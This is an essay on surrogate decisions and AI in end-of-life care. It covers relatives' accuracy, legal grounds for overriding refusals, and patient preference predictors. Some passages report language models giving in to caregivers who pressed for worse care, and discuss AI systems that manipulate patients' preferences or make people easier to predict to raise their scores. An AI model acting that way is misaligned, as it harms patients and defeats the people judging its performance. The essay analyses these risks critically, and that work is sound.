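Relatives often speak for patients, but they may want something different from what the patient wants. Carr and Luth describe what clinicians call the "daughter in California", a relative who lives far away, arrives near the end of the patient's life and tries to undo what the family has decided. A surrogate is supposed to report the patient's wishes or protect the patient's interests, and has no authority to substitute their own.

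Language models seem to miss this distinction. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 450 cases written from clinical guidance on older adults, children and animals. In each case, a simulated caregiver asked a model for advice over up to five turns. The caregiver sometimes stated no preference and sometimes kept asking for an option the guidance rated as worse. The researchers counted how often a model that began with appropriate advice later gave inappropriate advice.

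| Model | No stated preference | Caregiver wants worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |

Most models resisted at first but gave in when the caregiver persisted. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of giving in rose from 7.1% after one turn to 42.0% after two. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while still stating its clinical objections.

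In 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers also tested the same request coming from the patient herself. The failure rate rose by 35.4 percentage points when the patient asked and 33.4 when her adult child did, a difference that chance could easily explain. In conversations where the caregiver wanted worse care, only 12.6% of the responses where the model first failed included a question about the patient's preferences or a suggestion to check them. In conversations without a failure, 17.5% of the final responses did.

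The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged the conversations. On a subset of them, a caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 46.7 percentage points according to the model's judgments, and by 20.0 and 16.7 according to those of two medical trainees. The study also defines appropriate care by clinical guidance, so a model could count as failing when it helps a competent patient carry out an informed refusal, as a good doctor would. The similarity between the two settings is therefore more worrying than the failures themselves, because deferring to a patient about her own body is often right, while deferring to her son is usually wrong, at least until someone has asked her what she wants.

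Whoever is typing may have more influence on a model than the patient does. In Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas, where the patient's wish was one fact in a written case, models gave autonomy little weight. Here the wish came from the user, who kept repeating it, and the models often yielded.

Mishra and colleagues told models in the children's cases to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's concerns. In the harder conversations, where the caregiver also pressed a personal concern such as cost or fear, this instruction reduced the failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For adult patients, a better instruction would be to ask first who the patient is and what she has said.

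### Changing the preference instead of the outcome

An AI system that talks to someone for months can also change what that person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when a system's actions affect the preferences by which its designers judge it. The standard mathematics assumes that preferences stay fixed. If preferences can change, designers have to decide whether to use the person's preferences from before, during or after the interaction.

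Suppose Marsh begins with a w of 0.2, and a persuasive system could talk her into caring only about survival, a w of 1.

| Whose weight counts | Leave her view alone, no surgery | Persuade her, then operate |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh beforehand (w = 0.2) | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Marsh afterwards | 0.31 | 0.50 |

A system that scores results by a patient's later preferences will persuade her to care only about being alive, and she might sincerely thank it afterwards. Its score improves even if she never has the operation, because she is more likely to be alive than to be alive at home.

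Scoring by her original weight removes that incentive, but it also ignores legitimate changes of mind. If Marsh learned how well people adapt to nursing homes and revised her view, the system would keep acting on a preference she had given up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the objective and find that each either permits influence people would object to or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious objectives lets the system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every relevant version of the person's preferences.

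Informing Marsh and manipulating her both change w, so the mathematics can't distinguish them. Medicine relies instead on rules about the process. A doctor may present evidence and make a recommendation, but may not lie, hide options or wear a patient down. The experiments with pre-marked directives show how easily patients can be manipulated, even by a form. Designers could impose similar rules on an AI system as constraints. They could also record what a person wanted before the system first advised her, so that someone else can check later whether the system changed her mind and how.

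*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values, and a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. A woman torn between a longer life and staying in her own home may not know exactly how much of one she would trade for the other, or there may be no exact amount, so any single w would be partly invented. Rational choice theory also doesn't establish which preferences deserve to be satisfied. The paper proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should be able to agree on. Developers' written rules for their models are a step in this direction.

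The proposal changes treatment decisions less than it may appear to, because the standards of a doctor's role already include accepting a competent refusal. Marsh's "no" binds her surgeon because the decision is hers, and it would do so even if it were poor evidence of what would satisfy her most. The proposal is weakest in how the role is negotiated, since hospitals, insurers and regulators all have a stake in medical AI, and Newark showed what can happen when an institution's needs shape the standard. The stakeholders could agree on a role that still serves the patient badly if she has little say in it.

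### Grounds for overriding a refusal

Law and medical ethics recognise several grounds for not acting on a patient's stated wish.

| Ground | What someone must show | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | She can't understand, weigh or communicate this decision | A surrogate decides, starting from her earlier wishes |
| Coercion | Another person's pressure produced her answer | Asking her again in private |
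| Error | She relied on a false belief, or meant a different situation | Correcting the mistake and asking again |
| Emergency | Nobody can discover her wishes in time | Treatment until somebody can |
| Harm to others | Her choice seriously endangers other people | The least restriction that protects them |

Incapacity, coercion and error all cast doubt on whether a stated preference is the patient's own decision about her actual situation. In a 1992 English case, a 20-year-old woman known as T refused a blood transfusion after time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. Staff had led her to believe that she probably wouldn't need blood and that good substitutes existed. When her life was in danger and she could no longer speak, doctors gave her blood, and the Court of Appeal held that they had acted lawfully. Her mother's influence had undermined the refusal, and T had not been considering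 a situation in which she would die without blood. If staff had been able to wake her, they could have corrected the mistake and asked again. Paperwork can contain errors too. Carr and Luth cite an analysis that found contradictory orders on 10% of POLSTs.

Only harm to others can justify overriding a competent adult's free and informed choice. It justifies isolating someone with infectious tuberculosis, for example. Courts have sometimes stretched this exception to cover harm to a patient's children. In 1964 a federal judge in Washington ordered a transfusion for a baby's mother, partly on the ground that the state had an interest in preventing her from abandoning the child. New York's highest court rejected that reasoning in *Fosmire v. Nicoleau* in 1990 and held that a competent mother could refuse blood.

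The fact that treatment would save a patient's life should not be on the list of reasons to override her refusal. There are arguments for including it, since death is irreversible and ends every later choice, and many people who expected to hate a disabled life turn out to value it. But refusals of life-sustaining treatment matter most when the treatment would work. If saving a life were enough to override them, patients could refuse only treatment that wouldn't have saved them, and the right to refuse would disappear. Unlike incapacity or error, the fact that treatment would save her also gives no reason to think that the patient's decision is mistaken or not her own.

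In 1979 Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at an Ontario hospital after a car crash. She carried a card on which she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood in all circumstances. David Shulman, the doctor on duty, read the card but gave her transfusions that may well have saved her life. She recovered and sued him, and the courts awarded her $20,000 for battery. Doctors may act in an emergency when they don't know a patient's wishes, but Shulman knew Malette's, so the emergency did not excuse him.

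Attempted suicide is the hardest case for this view, since doctors routinely save people who have just tried to die. Fagerlin and Schneider quote an estimate that only 10% to 14% of people who survive an attempt die by suicide in the following ten years. This supports rescue because it suggests that the wish to die was often temporary. Severe distress may also have impaired the person's judgement. These reasons for doubt don't apply to a patient who has calmly and consistently refused dialysis for six months.

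A life at stake justifies more careful checking. Many ethicists and courts hold that the graver the consequences of a choice, the surer doctors should be that the patient has the capacity to make it. Before accepting Marsh's refusal of surgery, her surgeon might reasonably talk to her twice, see her without her daughter and ask her to explain the risks in her own words. But he may wrongly treat the refusal itself as proof that she lacks capacity, and so override her preference anyway. A hospital that regulators judge on deaths has an incentive to do that. So would an AI system rewarded for patients' survival, if its designers let it decide which refusals were valid. Someone whose results don't depend on whether the patient survives should judge her capacity.

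## Predicting the wishes of people who can no longer state them

If Edith Marsh had a severe stroke before anyone had recorded her wishes, her daughter would probably have to say what Edith would have wanted. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when a key decision was due. Relatives often guess wrong, and since 2007 researchers have proposed that a computer could help by predicting the patient's choice. No such predictor was in clinical use by 2025, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025).

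### How often relatives are right

The usual estimate is that surrogates predict patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) traces this estimate to 16 studies. Researchers described hypothetical situations to patients, such as a coma after a stroke with little hope of waking, and asked whether they would want a treatment such as CPR. Each patient's surrogate separately predicted the answer. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

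*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* breaks surrogates' average accuracy down into 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health and 58% for scenarios involving dementia, so surrogates do worst in a situation where patients often need them. Talking beforehand did not improve predictions in the 16 studies as a whole. But a later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, so some conversations may help.

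Perfect accuracy is also an unrealistic standard, because patients change their answers. In the meta-analysis that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 71% of preferences were the same at a second interview. A daughter who remembered her mother's earlier answers perfectly could still be wrong almost three times in ten.

Surrogates' high accuracy may only mean that the question was easy. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* compared the answers of 200 patients and their surrogates about treatment for a hypothetical stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

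Relatives tend to be more confident than their accuracy justifies. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over with those of their partners. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but between 35% and 81% gave the right answer, depending on the question.

People may make these errors partly because they draw on their own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) summarises a study of this that Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026. Nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness and said whether the surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment. Those who would want such treatment themselves were more likely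 to recommend it. Participants endorsed it in 39.8% of cases when the patient's mind had been normal before the illness and in 21.5% when the patient had dementia.

The participants were judging invented cases that left out the chance of survival and the severity of the dementia. Someone who knows nothing else about a patient may also reasonably start from their own preferences. But that does not explain why, even when the patient had a directive requesting life-sustaining treatment, participants were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia.

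### What the predictors use and how researchers tested them

Shalowitz and colleagues tested the first predictor, a single rule drawn from American opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. The rule uses no information about the patient as a person, yet it was as accurate as family surrogates on the scenarios that gave enough detail to apply it. Those scenarios were probably easier than average, since surrogates scored about ten percentage points above their usual 68% on them. Many of the scenarios described the prognosis only in words, so the researchers had to decide which descriptions counted as hopeless.

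In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. It would use a large survey that asked people about their age, religion, education, health, experiences and values, and which treatments they would want in various situations. A doctor would enter the details of a patient who could no longer decide, and the program would use the answers of similar people to estimate the probability that the patient would want a treatment. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for it. Doctors and families could use the estimate in their discussions, follow it unless the surrogate objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

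Starke, Schopp and colleagues built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to train three models to predict whether a person would want CPR. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted the participants' wishes better than the participants' partners did.

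This is a modest gain over predicting that everyone wants CPR, which would have been right for 63.3% of Meier and colleagues' sample from the same survey. Partners could also answer "don't know", which would lower their measured accuracy if the comparison counted those answers as errors. The survey question was about CPR in the person's current state of health, so the answers are weak evidence of what that person would want with advanced dementia.

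*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate predictor for each patient. Developers would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on material by or about the patient, which could include emails, social media posts, medical records, interviews about hypothetical treatments and answers from relatives. The model would predict which treatment she would choose, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision, for example how much say her family should have.

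The team had still not completed a detailed prototype when it published a long reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). To show that such a system is plausible, the reply cites a study in which language models imitated 1,052 people after reading interviews with them. The models matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as consistently as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be far better than most surrogates achieve, but these figures are on different scales. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, the models would have matched 68%, the usual figure for surrogates. The survey also covered social attitudes rather than medical choices.

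Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, came closer to a clinical setting. They wrote cases about 50 imaginary patients who could not decide for themselves, each with five alternative sets of values. Language models read a case and a set of values and recommended for or against a treatment. Three experts rated the recommendations 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. The models did best with short free-text descriptions of those values. But they were given the patient's values, information that doctors usually lack.

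Language models can also predict a person's choices from a sample of her earlier ones, with mixed success. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, now an old model, predicted about 70% of people's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested predictions of people's moral choices about who should receive a donated kidney. Twenty examples of a person's choices barely improved the language models' predictions, while a small neural network fitted to the same examples was right 82% of the time. The examples therefore contained information that the language models failed to use, and a simpler method may sometimes be better.

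None of these tests used a real decision about a patient who had lost capacity.

| Predictor | Tested on | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, 2007 | Scenarios from earlier studies of surrogates | 78.5% correct | Surrogates, 78.4% |
| Population-based predictor, 2014 | Not built | None | None |
| Personalised predictor, 2024 | Not built | None | None |
| Language models given patients' values, 2024 | 50 imaginary patients | 3.58 out of 5 for reflecting values | None; experts gave the ratings |
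| Swiss machine-learning models, 2025 | 1,811 survey participants | Up to 70.6% correct | Partners, who did worse |
| GPT-4 given sample answers | Hypothetical treatment choices | About 70% correct | Typical accuracy of surrogates |

Hypothetical tests are hard to avoid because, as Earp and colleagues point out, nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction was right, and a patient who recovers may have changed her mind. They suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity, by comparing what these people say then with predictions made from earlier data.

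### Does an accurate prediction respect the patient?

Some critics would object to a predictor even if it were always right. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares using population data to predict a patient's wishes to sentencing an offender partly by the reoffending rate of his race. Just as a sentence should depend on facts about the offender himself, Sharadin thinks a decision about resuscitation should depend on what disposes this patient to want or refuse it.

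The comparison is strongest when the prediction decides the matter, and weaker when a surrogate who knows little about the patient uses it as one piece of evidence. Without the prediction, she would often rely on her own preference or a hospital default, neither of which is specific to the patient. Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to meet this objection. They also reject the demand that a predictor understand the patient's reasons. A son may correctly report that his father refused a treatment without being able to explain why, and nobody thinks he has disrespected his father by doing so.

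A personalised predictor raises a different objection, because people write emails and posts to joke, argue or impress their friends, not to give medical instructions. The philosopher Marco Annoni argues that respect for autonomy requires a preference that the patient expressed through an act of self-determination. Funer and Hempeler make a similar point about directives, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. A directive is both evidence of what someone would choose and a choice in itself, while an inference from their messages is only evidence.

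Earp and colleagues largely accept this ranking. They want to use predictions when no adequate instruction exists, preferably with the patient's advance permission for each kind of data. They add that people may also present a polished version of themselves when they plan their care in front of relatives or doctors. That is true, but a patient planning her care at least knows that her answers will be used to guide it.

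In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Beatrice Marchegiani (2026) accepts the aim of using personal evidence but thinks a fine-tuned model is the wrong tool. If the patient's data reveal her preference, Marchegiani argues, doctors and relatives should read what she wrote. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with general patterns from its original training and may present the result as her personal view.

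Her example is Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. If Alice had told a friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and dependent on a machine, that message, with its date and context, would be more useful than a model's verdict. But if she had spent years defending her church's teaching against withdrawing life support and had recently told a friend in private that she doubted it, a fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the older view because it appears more often in the data.

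Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find a patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. Surrogates and doctors would weigh them. This makes errors easier to catch, but it could show the patient's family private messages about an affair or an illness. Nicholas and colleagues' results also suggest that surrogates might interpret mixed evidence according to their own values.

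The choice between unhelpful and unnecessary also leaves out the case where there is only indirect evidence of a patient's wishes. Marsh may never have mentioned ventilators, but she may have turned down a move to her daughter's house, cancelled a tiring course of treatment and often talked about her garden. None of these facts settles the question, but together they could make one answer more likely. Marchegiani could reply that a model would have to learn from other people what such facts usually mean. It would, but a thoughtful relative also relies on general knowledge of people.

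In their 2026 reply, completed before Marchegiani's article appeared, Earp and colleagues treat the risk that a model will fall back on its general training as a technical problem that experiments should settle. They suggest that a model could give reasons for its predictions. It might cite a dated email in which the patient, writing to a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive like that. But Marchegiani notes that developers have no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular item in its training data, so someone would still have to find the email and check it. A system that was good at finding such evidence would have much in common with her search tool.

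A confident answer could also overwhelm the family. Earp and colleagues acknowledge this danger and want the tool to be optional, with people remaining responsible for the decision. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a member of the team, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but surrogates wanted to control how doctors used the predictions. Some worried that hospitals might use them to deny expensive care.

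In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using predicted preferences to help judge a patient's best interests, which avoids much of the dispute about autonomy. Doctors already decide by best interests when nobody knows what a patient would have chosen. Predictions could make those judgements faster, more accurate and more consistent, even if critics are right that impersonal data cannot support a substituted judgement.

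The two standards can lead to different treatment even with the same data. In the earlier example of 100 patients with Marsh's odds, 60 would choose surgery, so surgery is the best prediction of her choice. But operating on all 100 would leave them worse off on average, so a doctor who wanted the best expected result for her would not operate.

### When accuracy becomes the objective

A developer could reward an AI system for choosing what a model predicts the patient would want. This is better than rewarding survival alone, but agreement with people's recorded choices is also a single measured outcome, and a system can score well on it while making the worse kind of mistake.

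Suppose that 70 of 100 patients would want CPR and 30 would not. One predictor predicts "yes" for everyone. Another correctly predicts 15 of the 30 refusals but also predicts refusal for 15 patients who would want CPR. Both are right 70% of the time. In the table, an unwanted attempt counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongly permitted death as 9, as in the earlier threshold rule. This assumes that an unwanted attempt does the same harm whether or not it works.

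| Predictor | Unwanted attempts | Attempts wrongly withheld | Total harm if CPR always works | Total harm if CPR works 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Recognises half the refusals | 15 | 15 | 150 | About 16 |

The second predictor does five times as much harm as the first to patients whom CPR would save, but about half as much to very frail patients. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two predictors in either group.

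A system rewarded for correct yes-or-no answers will predict "yes" whenever it puts the chance that a patient wants treatment above 50%. This treats withholding wanted treatment and giving unwanted treatment as equally bad, a value judgement that may have gone unnoticed. If wrongly letting a patient die is nine times as bad as giving unwanted CPR, and CPR is likely to work, staff should go ahead whenever the chance that the patient wants it is above 10%. A predictor should therefore report a probability and leave the threshold to the people responsible for the decision. Developers should also check that the probabilities are reliable, so that about 40 of every 100 patients with a predicted chance of 40% do want the treatment.

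Under a 10% threshold, a predictor as accurate as the Swiss models would probably change few emergency decisions, because its estimated probability of refusal would seldom exceed 90%. It might be more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to continue ventilation after several weeks, when the two errors may be closer in seriousness and there is time to discuss the evidence.

The designers may also want something other than agreement with past choices. Earp and colleagues say they want to find treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen otherwise out of irrational fear. Their example is someone who would have refused a drug he needed because he was terrified of needles. Doctors would have good reason to look for another way to give him the drug. But comparing predictions with people's choices cannot show whether a system has found their deeper values,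 and a system said to know those values could be used to explain away almost any refusal.

Sharadin adds that a system rewarded only for accuracy can also improve its score by making people easier to predict. It cannot do this to someone already unconscious, but it could influence her earlier. Some commentators have suggested that a predictor could draft a directive for the patient to approve. The draft would act as a default, like Halpern and colleagues' pre-marked forms, and the predictor would appear more accurate because some patients had adopted its suggestions. Recording patients' own choices first would guard against this.

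### What a predictor should do with a refusal

Staff should look for an explicit decision before they consult a predictor. If Marsh has validly refused a treatment and the refusal covers her present situation, staff don't need to predict her wishes. The people who proposed these predictors broadly agree, since they intended them for patients whose wishes are unknown or whose instructions are insufficient.

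A developer might still treat the refusal as one more piece of data. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people like Marsh would want CPR, and that 2% of them have a form refusing it by mistake. Suppose also that half of the 100 who don't want CPR have a form refusing it. That makes 18 mistaken forms and 50 correct ones, so a person with a form has a 26% chance of wanting CPR. If the system recommends CPR whenever that chance is above 10%, it would recommend resuscitating Marsh despite her refusal.

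If only 500 of the 1,000 wanted CPR, there would be 10 mistaken forms and 250 correct ones. The chance that Marsh's form was mistaken would then be about 4%, and the system would honour it. Her refusal would therefore protect her less if most people like her wanted CPR, although patients who differ from the majority most need a way to say so. A refusal should be a hard constraint, applied before any prediction begins. Doubts about its validity should come from facts about her and the document, such as a missing signature or evidence that she later withdrew it.

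A directive that requests treatment needs similar protection from being overridden by predictions, although doctors don't have to provide treatment that cannot work. Without that protection, a model trained on the public's answers could discount the requests of people with dementia, as participants in the study by Nicholas and colleagues did.

Predictions can still help with questions that a refusal leaves open. If Marsh refused long-term ventilation and now needs a ventilator for a few hours during an operation, her earlier messages might help her daughter work out whether she meant to refuse that too. While Marsh can still speak for herself, a large mismatch between a prediction and her form could prompt her doctor to check that she filled in the form correctly.
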